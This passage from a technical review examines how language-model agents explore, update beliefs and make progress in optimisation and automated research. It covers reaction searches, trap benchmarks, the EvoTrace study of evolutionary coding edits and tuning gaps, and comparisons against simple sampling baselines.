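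Chemical knowledge was worth about one extra batch of tests compared with blind mode, but the uncertainty range is −0.2 to 2.6 batches, so the benefit may be zero. The knowledge sometimes did harm, as with one reaction for which the best ligand (a molecule that attaches to the metal catalyst) is CgMe-PPh. GPT-5.4 used this ligand in 48.5 per cent of its choices in blind mode but only 5.6 per cent in default mode, where it mostly chose X-Phos. CgMe-PPh is obscure, with 13 Google Scholar results when searched with palladium, compared with about 2,600 for X-Phos.

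### What the choices favoured

To describe how each agent chose, Akke and colleagues fitted a formula for the probability that it would pick candidate x:

P(x) ∝ exp(V × μ(x) + U × σ(x))

Here μ(x) is the predicted score of x and σ(x) is the uncertainty of that prediction, both in standard deviations. V measures how strongly the agent favours high predictions, and U measures how strongly it favours high uncertainty. A single Gaussian process with fixed settings supplied μ and σ for every agent. Changing its settings barely affected the ranking of the agents by U.

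In blind mode with reasoning on, V was about 2.3 and U about −2.8. If two candidates had the same predicted score but one was a standard deviation more uncertain, the models were therefore about 16 times less likely to pick the more uncertain one (e^2.8 ≈ 16).

The researchers applied the same formula to six statistical rules. These included greedy selection, which picks the candidate with the highest prediction, and the upper confidence bound (UCB), which picks the one with the highest total of prediction plus twice the uncertainty. Thompson sampling draws one plausible version of the whole landscape from the statistical model and picks the best candidate in it. Directed evolution uses no predictions and makes one random change to the best candidate so far.

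With reasoning on, the language models avoided uncertainty more than any rule that uses predictions. Their new candidates also differed from the nearest tested candidate in fewer components than those chosen by any rule except directed evolution. Turning reasoning on made the models stay closer to past candidates. Akke and colleagues call this tendency *context-stickiness*. Giving the models the statistical tool moved their U about halfway towards the values for the rules that use uncertainty.

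### Testing how beliefs change

An agent could stay close to old candidates because it clings to its first ideas or because it reads too much into the latest results. Two tests can distinguish these explanations. Both rely on a rational agent's confidence being a martingale, which means the agent may expect its confidence to change but can't predict in which direction. If it expected its confidence in a ligand to rise after the next experiment, it should already be more confident.

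Suppose that one of two ligands, A and B, belongs to the best candidate, and an agent gives A a probability of 0.75. An experiment will favour the right ligand 75 per cent of the time. The chance that it favours A is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. Here is how three agents might respond:

| | Belief in A if the result favours A | Belief in A if it favours B | Average new belief | Belief movement | Uncertainty reduction |
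|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses Bayes' rule | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Overreacts (ignores its earlier belief) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.188 | 0 |
| Entrenches (ignores bad news) | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.050 | 0.175 |

The *Martingale score* is the slope of a line that predicts the change in belief from the current belief. It is zero for the Bayesian agent. The overreacting agent's belief falls by an average of 0.19 from 0.75 and, by symmetry, rises by an average of 0.19 from 0.25, so its slope is −0.75. A positive slope indicates entrenchment.

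The belief-movement test, which the economists Augenblick and Rabin published in 2021, compares the last two columns, movement and reduction in uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probabilities, and uncertainty is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. For a rational agent, the two columns should match on average. An agent is overreacting if movement exceeds the reduction in uncertainty and entrenched if it falls short.

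To apply these tests, Akke and colleagues had GPT-5-mini read 13,484 reasoning traces, the text a model writes before it answers. For each option, such as a ligand or a temperature, GPT-5-mini estimated the probability that the model that wrote the trace gave to that option being part of the best candidate.

These readings contain errors, which can make a rational agent look as if it overreacts. Suppose an agent's belief stays at 0.50, but the judge reads it as 0.60 in one round and 0.50 in the next. The record shows a high belief followed by a fall. If the judge reads 0.40 and then 0.50, the record shows a low belief followed by a rise. Both patterns produce a negative slope. The researchers correct this by also using the reading from the round before:

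M = Cov(bₜ₊₁ − bₜ, bₜ₋₁) / Cov(bₜ, bₜ₋₁)

where bₜ is the reading in round t. The error in bₜ₋₁ doesn't affect the later change, so it can't create a false slope. Random errors also make consecutive changes in belief tend to point in opposite directions, which lets the researchers estimate the extra movement and subtract it. On a simulated Bayesian agent with noisy readings, the corrections moved the slope from −0.035 to 0.002 and the excess movement from 0.024 to −0.001.

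After these corrections, every model still appeared to overreact in all three modes. Beliefs moved most after the first batch of results, about three times as much as in later rounds.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the score, had found the opposite. When models forecast events, discussed questions of value and judged academic papers, their beliefs moved further in the direction they already leaned. Measurement error can't explain that result, because it pushes the score towards overreaction. Both studies may be right, since an agent can hold too firmly to an opinion while it reasons and still abandon it too quickly when new measurements arrive.

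However, overconfidence could explain some of the apparent overreaction. Suppose the Bayesian agent in the table assigns A a probability of 0.75 when A is right only half the time. It updates correctly, but its average belief falls to 0.70 and its movement exceeds the reduction in uncertainty by 0.05. Akke and colleagues found that the stated probabilities were clearly overconfident, but couldn't tell whether the language models or the judge caused this. The large first adjustment may partly reflect a model correctly abandoning an overconfident guess.

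### Unable to explore, or unwilling?

The models mentioned exploration in 92 per cent of their reasoning traces. They usually acted on it, since 94 per cent of their exploratory hypotheses named at least one option that the model then included in its batch. Yet for models without the tool, a stronger stated intention to explore had almost no correlation with how far the new candidates were from old ones or how rare their components were. This can happen when a model tests an untried ligand but keeps the base, solvent, temperature and concentration of its best result, so that only one of the five components changes.

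Akke and colleagues conclude that the models try to explore but can't tell which candidates would be informative, rather than preferring safe choices. A preference should respond to instructions, so the researchers added a sentence telling the models to consider every candidate and to think about reducing uncertainty. The added sentence made the models slightly less averse to uncertainty in blind mode but had no significant effect on the direct measures of exploration. Supplying an uncertainty estimate through the tool helped more.

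They also removed the list of past results from the agent's prompt, so that the agent could learn from the data only through the tool, and they removed the tool's filters at the same time. U then rose to about the level of Thompson sampling, and the agent's stated intentions matched its choices more closely. A further test with GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 confirmed that removing the list, rather than the filters, caused most of the change.

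This is good evidence that the list of results biases choices towards old candidates. It is weaker evidence about competence, because the tool recommends the candidates and may be responsible for the extra exploration. An agent can explore by having the tool rank candidates by UCB, even if it can't recognise an informative candidate itself.

The recovery was also incomplete. With the list in default mode, the share of components that differed between a candidate and the nearest tested one was about 30 percentage points lower for the two models than for random candidates. Removing the list reduced this gap to about 25 points, close to the gap for greedy selection, while the gap for UCB was about 15. The agents' scores did not improve detectably either. Some of the datasets may reward local search, in which case staying close to good results does little harm to scores, but seven datasets are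 too few to test this.

It therefore remains unclear whether the models are unable to identify informative candidates or simply prefer safe ones. The researchers acknowledge that they tried only one instruction. The prompt also described the task as active learning and asked for hypotheses that "maximize discovery potential", so a model might write about exploration because the prompt called for it. A more direct test would ask a model only to name the candidates whose results would be most informative, with no reward for high scores. Failure would indicate a lack of competence. If the model succeeded but still chose safe candidates in an ordinary search, a preference would be more likely.

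### Searches with traps

JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, tested exploration in January 2026 on problems designed to punish a greedy search:

- In **HillSearch**, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve. The curve has seven low hills and one narrow peak at least four times as high.
- In **TreeSearch**, the model follows branches to find the highest reward. Some branches start well and then level off, while others start badly but end much higher.
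- In **MaxSatSearch**, the model sets 15 true-or-false variables to satisfy as many of 120 hidden conditions as possible. Eighty of them are copies of one condition on four variables, and the score gives no hint of how close the model is to meeting it.

For each problem, the researchers wrote a baseline in a few lines of code. The HillSearch baseline spreads 80 per cent of its queries across the whole range and uses the rest near the best point. The MaxSatSearch baseline spends half its queries on random settings and then changes one variable at a time. A random setting meets the repeated condition with probability 1/16, so 24 random settings have a 79 per cent chance of including one that does.

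These are average scores with 48 queries, as a fraction of the maximum. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini ran with minimal reasoning:

| | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | GPT-5, best of four runs of 12 queries | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HillSearch | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| TreeSearch | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| MaxSatSearch | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

More reasoning did not reliably improve scores. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini scored lower on all three problems, although the smaller GPT-5 nano improved on HillSearch. In the runs that JafariRaviz and colleagues examined in detail, Qwen2.5-7B spent most of its remaining queries close to an early success.

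Splitting the budget between independent runs can help a searcher that gets stuck. If a run of 48 queries succeeds 30 per cent of the time and a run of 12 succeeds 20 per cent of the time, four runs of 12 have a 59 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8⁴). An ideal searcher can't benefit from splitting, because it could make all the same queries in a single run. Splitting helped GPT-5 greatly on TreeSearch but hardly at all on the other two problems.

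In another test, replacing the conversation with a periodic summary raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on HillSearch from 0.33 to 0.62 with six summaries. This fits the idea that accumulated context narrows a search, but the summaries also listed the largest unexplored gaps in the curve, which the model would otherwise have had to find itself.

The results don't show how often greedy behaviour does harm in ordinary research, because the problems contain deliberate traps and the designers chose the baselines' settings. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) found that greedy behaviour was adequate when the objective had many local minima but failed when the best solution was isolated. The models it tested still behaved greedily when prompted to act as Bayesian optimisers.

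### Separating strategy from candidate generation

If a language model proposes good candidates but struggles to balance exploration and exploitation, a designer can give the two jobs to different components. Almasi, Carbonati and Anahideh (2026), in *Multi-Agent LLMs for Adaptive Acquisition in Bayesian Optimization*, divided the work between two agents, both running the older model Llama 3.3 70B. A strategy agent assigns percentage weights, totalling 100, to exploitation and three forms of exploration. A generation agent then proposes a candidate that fits those weights.

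With 30 tests per run, the pair searched more steadily than a single agent. It was competitive with standard Bayesian optimisation on hyperparameter tuning and came close to it on a robot-control problem. It did worse on the Rosenbrock function, a standard test with a long, narrow valley. Progress along the valley is slow even when the search is going well, and the strategy agent mistook this slowness for stagnation and shifted towards exploration. Better candidate generation would not fix this, because the agent misjudged when exploration was useful.

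Pu, Lin and Chen (2026), in *Principle-Evolvable Scientific Discovery via Uncertainty Minimization*, instead leave the choice of experiment to Gaussian processes. The language model suggests general principles and specific hypotheses based on them, and the software tests the hypothesis with the lowest value of

(expected shortfall)² / information gain

The shortfall is how much worse the hypothesis should score than the best available, and the information gain is how much its result should reveal about which principle is right. A hypothesis with a shortfall of 0.2 and an information gain of 0.1 has a value of 0.4. One with a shortfall of 0.3 and an information gain of 0.45 has a lower value, 0.2, so the software tests it first, despite its lower expected score. With Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the system found solutions about 30 per cent better than those of the strongest earlier system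 on four simulated tasks. The system also revises its principles when results contradict them, so the selection rule may not account for all of the improvement.

In *JANUS*, one language-model agent writes proposals, and a separate component, also based on a language model, ranks them before any experiment by their expected improvement, information gain and value for later exploration. It adjusts the weights of these criteria according to recent progress and the remaining budget.

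GPT-5.6 Sol rated each of JANUS's proposals from one 50-experiment run on training a small language model for exploration, exploitation (refining a mechanism that already works) and information gain (settling which direction to pursue). A proposal can score highly on all three. Exploration was most prominent early in the run and rose again when progress stalled, while exploitation increased towards the end. Rises in information gain preceded large improvements.

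These ratings capture only stated intentions, which Akke and colleagues' results show can be a poor guide to what an agent actually explores. Some of the pattern is also built into the system, which changes its priorities when progress stalls or the budget runs low. In addition, the researchers smoothed each rating with an average that includes the next three experiments, so an apparent rise in the information-gain rating before an improvement may come from proposals written after it. Comparing the ratings with a measure of actual uncertainty, such as σ in Akke and colleagues' formula, would be a stronger test.

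### Whether the standard is fair to an agent with knowledge

A Gaussian process estimates uncertainty using only the test results. Suppose its prediction for a reaction in a particular solvent is very uncertain, but a chemist knows that the solvent boils away below the reaction temperature. She skips the test because she would learn nothing from it, yet the formula counts her choice as avoiding uncertainty. An agent with real prior knowledge might therefore have a low U for good reasons.

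In blind mode, the models choose between options such as "Lamborghini" and "birch", so chemical knowledge can't help them. With reasoning on, their U was about −2.8 in blind mode and −3.0 in default mode, so prior knowledge explains very little of their avoidance of uncertainty in this study.

Akke and colleagues use the Bayesian optimiser to diagnose behaviour and don't claim that its choices are the best possible. The belief tests need no outside optimiser, but an agent can pass them and still search badly. An agent that never changed its beliefs would pass, with a slope of zero and no excess movement, but would learn nothing. *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (2026) notes that the comparison with Bayesian optimisation is informal, because a language model has no explicit probability distribution or setting that balances exploration and exploitation.

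*Large Discovery Models* (2026) distinguishes exploration, which tests uncertain candidates within the existing search space, from discovery, which adds candidates from outside it. The Bayesian reference provides a comparison only for exploration, because a Gaussian process over a fixed list of ligands and solvents gives no uncertainty estimate for reactions outside that list.

More recent results suggest that agents with better tools can outperform a statistical optimiser. In *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (October 2026) gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a workspace in which it could write and run code. Given the same number of tests, the agent beat the best numerical optimiser in four of five domains. On six practical tasks, telling the agent what the variables meant raised its average score from 0.465 to 0.595. Adding detailed expert advice lowered the average to 0.569,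 because the advice helped on some tasks but misled the agent on others.

*Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) proposes that an agent should direct the search while a Bayesian program makes the predictions and chooses the test points. When Chen and colleagues restricted their agent to steering a Gaussian process, its score fell from 0.569 to 0.516. An agent that started the search freely and then handed over to TuRBO, an optimiser that searches within promising regions, scored 0.570, about the same as an agent left in charge throughout. The agent's knowledge seems to have been most useful early on, when there were few results for a statistical model to learn from.

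Chen and colleagues didn't measure whether their agent sought out uncertain candidates, so its success doesn't show that it lacked the stickiness Akke and colleagues found. But an agent that can write code has another way to overcome stickiness. On one chip-design task, Chen and colleagues' agent fitted its own statistical model to past layouts and used the model to construct the next one.

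## Whether score gains come from new ideas or from tuning

A higher score doesn't show how an agent achieved it. Suppose an agent raises a delivery-routing program's score from 0.60 to 0.70. It may have found a better routing algorithm, which could also help with other problems. It may have changed a constant from 0.5 to 0.3, which an ordinary optimiser could probably have done for less money. The language model may have reproduced a published solution from its training data. Or the new program may be better only on the test routes.

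A researcher can separate these explanations for a score gain if the agent's software saved every program, prompt and score and the evaluator still runs. Optimising the constants of an early program shows how much tuning alone could have achieved. If removing a new component lowers the score, that component contributed to it. Scoring the best program on tests that the search didn't use reveals overfitting. Rerunning a prompt without the search history gives some idea of what the model could already produce from its training.

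*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, May 2026) introduced EvoTrace, a dataset of records from 121 runs of four evolutionary systems: OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, EvoX and GEPA. In GEPA, the model also writes down lessons from past attempts. The tasks were six mathematical problems, such as circle packing, and ten problems from AtCoder programming contests. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and two DeepSeek models wrote the programs. Each run lasted 100 iterations, and together the runs produced 10,672 different programs. A companion package, EvoReplay, restores the search at a chosen point and reruns it with something changed.

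### Nine kinds of edit

The researchers read a sample of edits and sorted them into nine types:

| Edit type | What changes |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Only numbers or settings |
| Local refinement | Part of a routine, which keeps its role |
| Architectural change | A core part of the algorithm, replaced by a different approach |
| Composition | A new component, added alongside the old ones |
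| Efficiency | The same behaviour at a lower computing cost |
| Bug fix | An error in the code |
| Pruning | A component, which the edit removes |
| Refactor | The organisation of the code, but not its behaviour |
| External dependency | An outside software library, added or removed |

A DeepSeek model then labelled every edit in the dataset, giving two or more labels to 67 per cent of them. To check the labels, one of the researchers labelled 200 edits without seeing the model's answers, and the two chose exactly the same labels for 74.5 per cent of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.77 across the nine types. That is good agreement, but the 200 edits came from only three runs, and the researchers say the check failed for one type, external dependency.

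Hyperparameter tuning was the commonest type, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The researchers measured this with an odds ratio, which divides the odds of improvement for edits with a label by the odds for edits without it. The last column shows what each ratio would mean if 20 per cent of the other edits improved the score:

| Edit type | Edits | Odds ratio | Chance of improvement |
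|---|---|---|---|
| External dependency | 104 | 3.58 | 47% |
| Efficiency | 464 | 1.61 | 29% |
| Architectural change | 1,075 | 1.55 | 28% |

Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that most gains come from a few rare edit types and that the search spends most of its effort on other types. The first claim is doubtful. Tuning was the most common type of edit overall, and it was 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new best score, so it must have been the most common type there too. The type with the highest odds ratio also had the least reliable labels, and because an edit can have several labels, it is hard to tell which part of it helped. In the researchers' example of an external dependency, the model imported two numerical libraries but also replaced the entire algorithm.

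The amount of tuning also depends on the scaffold. On one contest problem, the researchers counted changed lines that differed from an earlier deleted line only in their numbers. These made up 20 per cent of the changes when a DeepSeek model edited the existing program, but 2 per cent when it rewrote the program in full. A researcher who saw only the first figure might have attributed the tuning to the model, although the editing format encouraged it.

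### Deleted lines that return

Some of the tuning repeatedly changed and restored the same line of code. One program used simulated annealing, a method that moves points at random and accepts some bad moves early on. A constant called the cooling rate sets how quickly it stops accepting them. The model changed this constant from 0.99992 to 0.99988, and four iterations later it restored the original line. It then deleted and later restored that line a second time.

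To measure how often deleted lines came back, the researchers compared each added line with those deleted earlier in the same lineage. In the median run, about 30 per cent of added lines matched an earlier deletion. A deleted line typically returned after five iterations, and the share of returning lines grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs.

The paper's main text describes these lines as identical to the deleted ones. However, according to its appendix, the 30 per cent also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, and changes to comments or spacing, so the share of exact repeats must be lower. Some growth is expected, because the list of deleted lines gets longer as a run continues and a new line has more chances to match one. A repeat can also be a sensible edit, such as putting back a constant that worked better. The 30 per cent doesn't measure how often a run wasted a test on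 a bad value it had already tried.

### Replaying the breakthroughs

The researchers also tested whether a breakthrough depended on luck. For each of 36 points at which a run had found a new best program, they gave a model the original prompt ten more times. Almost all the replies were programs that ran and passed the evaluator's checks, but almost none reproduced the original program. The median reply scored 76% as high as the original.

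Pelleriti and colleagues take this to mean that the gain is broadly reproducible even though the program is not. But the prompt includes the parent program, which already had a score of its own. Suppose the parent scored 0.90 and the breakthrough 1.00. A replay that scores 0.76 has recovered 76 per cent of the score and none of the gain, because it is worse than the parent. In one of the paper's examples, the replays reached 0.96 of the original score by reverting to the parent. A better measure would be

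(replay's score − parent's score) / (breakthrough's score − parent's score)

which is zero if the model merely returns the parent. Selection bias also lowers the replays' relative scores, since the researchers chose the original programs for having done unusually well. The experiment does show that the model can write many different working programs from the same prompt. It is much weaker evidence that another run would make the same progress.

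### The tuning gap

The most direct test of tuning treats a program p as a structure s with a list of constants θ, so that p = s(θ). In the annealing program, s is the algorithm and θ holds the cooling rate, the starting temperature and the number of restarts. If f is the score, then

tuning ceiling = the highest f(s(θ)) for any choice of θ

tuning gap = the run's final best score − the tuning ceiling

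A large positive gap means that better constants can't turn the earlier program into one as good as the final program. If the gap is zero or negative, they can. The researchers estimated the ceiling in four steps:

1. They took a program from the middle of a run.
2. A DeepSeek model chose up to eight constants and gave a range for each. It had to leave out numbers that define the problem, such as the 26 circles in circle packing.
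3. The software moved these constants into a list at the top of the program, so that an optimiser could change them.
4. The optimiser tested eight random settings, then 16 that it chose by Bayesian optimisation.

The researchers tuned the constants in 36 programs, with a median of six constants each. Tuning improved 22 programs and made no difference to eight. For the other six, the best of the 24 settings was worse than the original. For 15 programs, the researchers also report how the tuned score compared with the run's final best score. Tuning matched or beat it in 13 cases, by a median of 0.025. In a run on the Heilbronn problem, the agent had reached 0.521 after 100 iterations, while tuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886.

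For the mathematical problems, this is strong evidence that the later part of a run often achieves no more than 24 cheap tests would. It says much less about the earlier part, because the optimiser started from a structure that the agent had already developed. Here is an invented example:

| Program | Score as written | Score after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the run | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Middle | 0.70 | 0.87 |
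| End | 0.85 | 0.95 |

Most of the progress in the run came from changes to the program's structure, since the starting program reaches only 0.50 after tuning. The second half of the run also improved the structure, since the final program does better than the middle one when both have good constants. The tuning gap for the middle program is 0.85 − 0.87 = −0.02, which makes the second half look unnecessary, but this compares a tuned middle program with an untuned final one. Pelleriti and colleagues made the same kind of comparison, tuning only programs from the middle of runs. Tuning the first and last programs as well would show how much each half of a run contributed.

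The researchers suggest publishing each score alongside the tuning ceiling. This would make comparisons between systems fairer, because a program that exposes more of its constants gives an optimiser more values to adjust.

### Evidence from other tasks

Tuning does not explain all of the score gains in larger projects. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), an agent that could change only settings and the architecture failed to beat a hand-tuned system. A version that could also make other kinds of changes did much better, but it had additional agents to review its work. The paper attributes much of the gain to those agents, so the added freedom may not have been the main reason.

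Some agents tune too little. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) added explicit advice on tuning to the agent AIDE, and AIDE's scores improved on seven of nine machine-learning competitions. The largest gains came on tasks where AIDE had been doing badly.

Many changes fall between adjusting a constant and inventing an algorithm. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents 12 hours and eight GPUs to improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks. On every benchmark, at least one agent succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average improvement, 10.4 per cent, and used tuning more than any other strategy. Yet one of its largest gains came from replacing the component that finds volcanic cones in images of Mars with a different detector, which raised average precision from 16.5 to 30.4. An optimiser that could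 adjust only the original detector's constants would not have made this switch, although the replacement was an already published method.

New methods seem to be rare. In mid-2026, Li and colleagues tested seven models on the 36 AutoLab tasks and used language models to judge each model's best solution to each task. The judges counted only three of the 252 solutions as novel approaches. They may have missed some new ideas or mistaken some old ones for new, but such errors are unlikely to change the overall result.

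Agents may also propose more ambitious changes than they end up using. In *AutoRL* (November 2026), a team of agents improved the reinforcement learning of a small Qwen3 model. Only 12 of the agents' 131 proposals were for parameter tuning, but nine of the 20 plans they adopted were. Of the other adopted plans, ten repaired the data or the grading of answers, and one extended the reward. None changed the underlying learning rule. The two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable, because the agents merged similar proposals before adopting them. Even so, counting only the adopted changes would give a misleading impression of what the agents considered.

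### Public and private contest scores

For the programming contests, Pelleriti and colleagues could check whether the gains were real, because the agents had improved their programs using public test cases and AtCoder ranks entrants on private ones. The researchers rescored the starting program and the successive best programs on the private tests for 30 combinations of system and problem.

By their count, nine combinations improved on both sets of tests. Another nine improved on the public tests but got worse on the private ones, and in the remaining 12 the private result didn't move. Most of the losses were small, but three were larger than 200 rating points. These were some of the biggest changes in either direction:

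| System | Problem | Change in private rating |
|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve | ahc015 | +2,194 |
| OpenEvolve | ahc026 | +1,735 |
| OpenEvolve | ahc024 | +1,606 |
| ShinkaEvolve | ahc024 | −1,610 |
| OpenEvolve | ahc046 | −1,995 |

On problem ahc024, both systems raised their public scores, but one system's program became much better and the other's much worse. Someone who saw only the public scores would have recommended both programs. The researchers found that overfitting was easier to predict from the problem than from the system. On ahc027, for example, three of the four systems lost points.

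The private scores show that a gain was false but not why. An agent may have adapted its program to peculiarities of the public cases, or it may have tried many programs and kept one that did well by luck. More public test cases would help with either problem.

### Ten weeks of architecture research

EvoTrace's runs are short. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, from August 2026, follows a single agent that tested roughly 100 hypotheses over about ten weeks, using 2,400 GPU-hours. The paper doesn't name the language model.

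The agent had to design an image classifier whose attention could compare only channels, each of which records how strongly one learned feature appears across the whole image. Most vision transformers instead use attention to compare different parts of an image. For each hypothesis, the agent wrote down its reasons, changed one thing, submitted a training run and ended its turn. When the result arrived, it kept or reverted the change by the same rule as autoresearch.

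On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, accuracy rose from 69.67 to 96.59 per cent. Of that gain, 79.5 per cent came from the first hypothesis, which added a feedforward layer, a standard part of a transformer, to each attention block. The log lists this as a configuration change because the agent only had to alter a setting. By the definitions in EvoTrace it might count as tuning, although it added a major component to the network. The agent didn't invent that component, so the largest gain in the project came from well-known practice.

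Progress then slowed. The agent accepted nine of its first 13 hypotheses but only six of the next 29, and those six gained an average of 0.17 percentage points. Some of these small gains may not be real, since the researchers didn't repeat every successful run with new random seeds. For three of the training choices, the better setting also flipped on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. Turning off mixup, which blends pairs of training images, had gained 0.68 points on the first dataset, but turning it back on gained 0.77 points on CIFAR-100.

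#### Caution after failures

After a bold idea failed, the agent made small, safe changes for several turns and returned to bold ideas only when a person prompted it. Late in the project, it found a modest improvement by compressing the attention calculation. Its next five hypotheses were variations on the compressed attention block, and all five failed. It repeatedly wrote that it should switch to a fundamentally different kind of operation, then proposed another variation on the next turn. It eventually tried a different operation, which also failed.

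The researchers attribute this retreat after failures to the language model itself, since the workflow allowed it to try another bold idea. They attribute the agent's broader preference for small changes mostly to the keep-or-revert rule, which doesn't let an agent develop a second design or return to an old one. As evidence, they note that the share of hypotheses that changed code, not just settings, jumped from 5 to 76 per cent partway through, with the same model. But the rule was in force before and after the jump. The researchers had instead given the agent access to published papers, permitted code changes and asked it to justify its hypotheses from the literature. The jump therefore shows that the agent responded to new instructions and tools, but not what it would have done under a different rule.

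The move to code changes didn't make individual gains larger, either. Excluding the first hypothesis, the average accepted change gained 0.29 points before the new instructions and 0.19 after them. The agent may have used up the easy improvements by then.

People made none of the day-to-day decisions, but they influenced the direction by pointing out a plateau, asking for structural innovation, and later supplying five example directions. The agent then tested versions of all five. The researchers acknowledge that they can't establish how typical any of this behaviour is, because they studied one run on one problem and had no human researcher or alternative workflow for comparison.

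### A run that changed direction

*Large Discovery Models*, also from August 2026, contains a log in which an agent did change its approach. The agent, based on Codex, ran 875 five-minute experiments on autoresearch and lowered val_bpb from about 1.069 to 0.956. Its instructions told it to review the whole record from time to time, ask whether the results supported its last hypothesis, and plan the next stage. The researchers divide the run into five phases:

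| Phase | Working hypothesis | Best val_bpb by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A larger network will help until training time runs short | 1.0101 |
| 2 | A cheap lookup table for short sequences of tokens can add capacity | 0.9907 |
| 3 | The rest of the network should shrink to suit the table | 0.9587 |
| 4 | The smaller network is the right size, and close results need repeat tests | 0.9578 |
| 5 | Spare memory on the GPU should go towards larger batches | 0.9559 |

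The biggest gain after the first phase came from reducing the network's width to 640 and then 512. Changing a single number like this usually counts as tuning, but the newly added lookup table had changed which width was best, so the gain can't be credited entirely to either the idea or the tuning. In the first phase, the agent had found that a larger network was better, and it reversed that conclusion only after adding the table. When it later removed part of the table, the results got worse.

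The first three phases produced about 98 per cent of the total improvement. The remaining 500 or so experiments were mostly local adjustments, and they lowered val_bpb by only 0.0027. By repeating some experiments, the agent estimated the noise at 0.0003 to 0.0005. If that is a standard deviation, the best-scoring of 500 equally good candidates would appear to improve val_bpb by 0.0009 to 0.0015, so chance could account for a third to a half of the late progress.

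This agent also worked under a keep-or-revert rule, so its run suggests that the rule alone does not confine an agent to small changes. But the two projects differ in other ways. The autoresearch agent could edit the training code from the beginning, was told to reflect, and got each result in five minutes. A typical run in the architecture project took two and a half hours, so a failed experiment wasted much more time.

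A simple prompt may be enough to get a cautious agent to try something else. In *Optimizing Expert-Designed Crystal Graph Networks for Band-Gap Prediction* (2026), an agent kept adjusting one kind of model for predicting an electronic property of crystals. The researchers added a "crowding score", which rises when new models closely resemble those already tried, and the software used it to prompt the agent for a new idea. The agent then tried a different kind of model, which at first did worse than the existing ones, but a refined version overtook them at experiment 19. By experiment 40 the error was down to 0.0699. A run without the prompt never got below 0.0721, despite running more than three times as many experiments.

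## Tests against random sampling and classical optimisers

To find out how much one part of an agent, such as its search strategy or its prompt, contributes to its score, researchers compare the agent with a *baseline*, a simpler method that has the same budget but lacks that part. What such a comparison measures depends on what the two sides share:

| Comparison | What both sides share | What the difference measures |
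|---|---|---|
| An agent and independent samples from its own model | Model, prompt, possible candidates | The search strategy, including any use of earlier scores |
| A language model and a classical optimiser choosing from the same list of settings | Possible candidates | The model's knowledge and judgement against the optimiser's statistics |
| One agent with two prompts | Model, search strategy, possible candidates | The advice in the prompt |
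| One agent with two versions of a problem | Model, search strategy | The space of possible candidates |

Without the right baseline, a model can get credit for work that a person did. Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku tune classifiers on eight tabular datasets in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* After one test, the system's accuracy was 88.7 per cent, compared with 83.7 per cent for random search. But that first test used a default configuration chosen by hand, and the system ran it before calling the model. When the researchers gave random search the same default, the model led by only 0.20 percentage points after two tests and trailed by 0.37 after twelve. On held-out data, the model's final choices were no better than the default.

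### Sampling with almost no search strategy

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested two simple methods. *Independent sampling* sends the model the same prompt repeatedly and keeps the best program. *Sequential conditioned sampling* generates programs in batches of 20. After the first batch, each prompt includes three programs from the previous batch, along with their scores. The method picks these three at random from the programs that ran, regardless of score. After ten batches it starts afresh.

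In February 2026, the researchers compared these methods with the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve on nine mathematical problems that AlphaEvolve had worked on. Each method had $20 per problem and used Gemini 2.5 models. The AlphaEvolve results are the published ones:

| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
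| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | Lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
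| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. These counts include two problems on which all three methods found the same answer. On the other seven, independent sampling won two and lost five, while sequential sampling won four and lost three. Sequential sampling therefore did about as well as ShinkaEvolve here, but independent sampling looks somewhat weaker.

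AlphaEvolve did better than all three methods on five problems. The largest gap is on the kissing number, the maximum number of equal spheres that can touch a central one. AlphaEvolve raised the record from 592 to 593, while none of the other three methods got past 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so its lead doesn't show that its search strategy is better. The experiment also doesn't show that simple sampling can replace AlphaEvolve.

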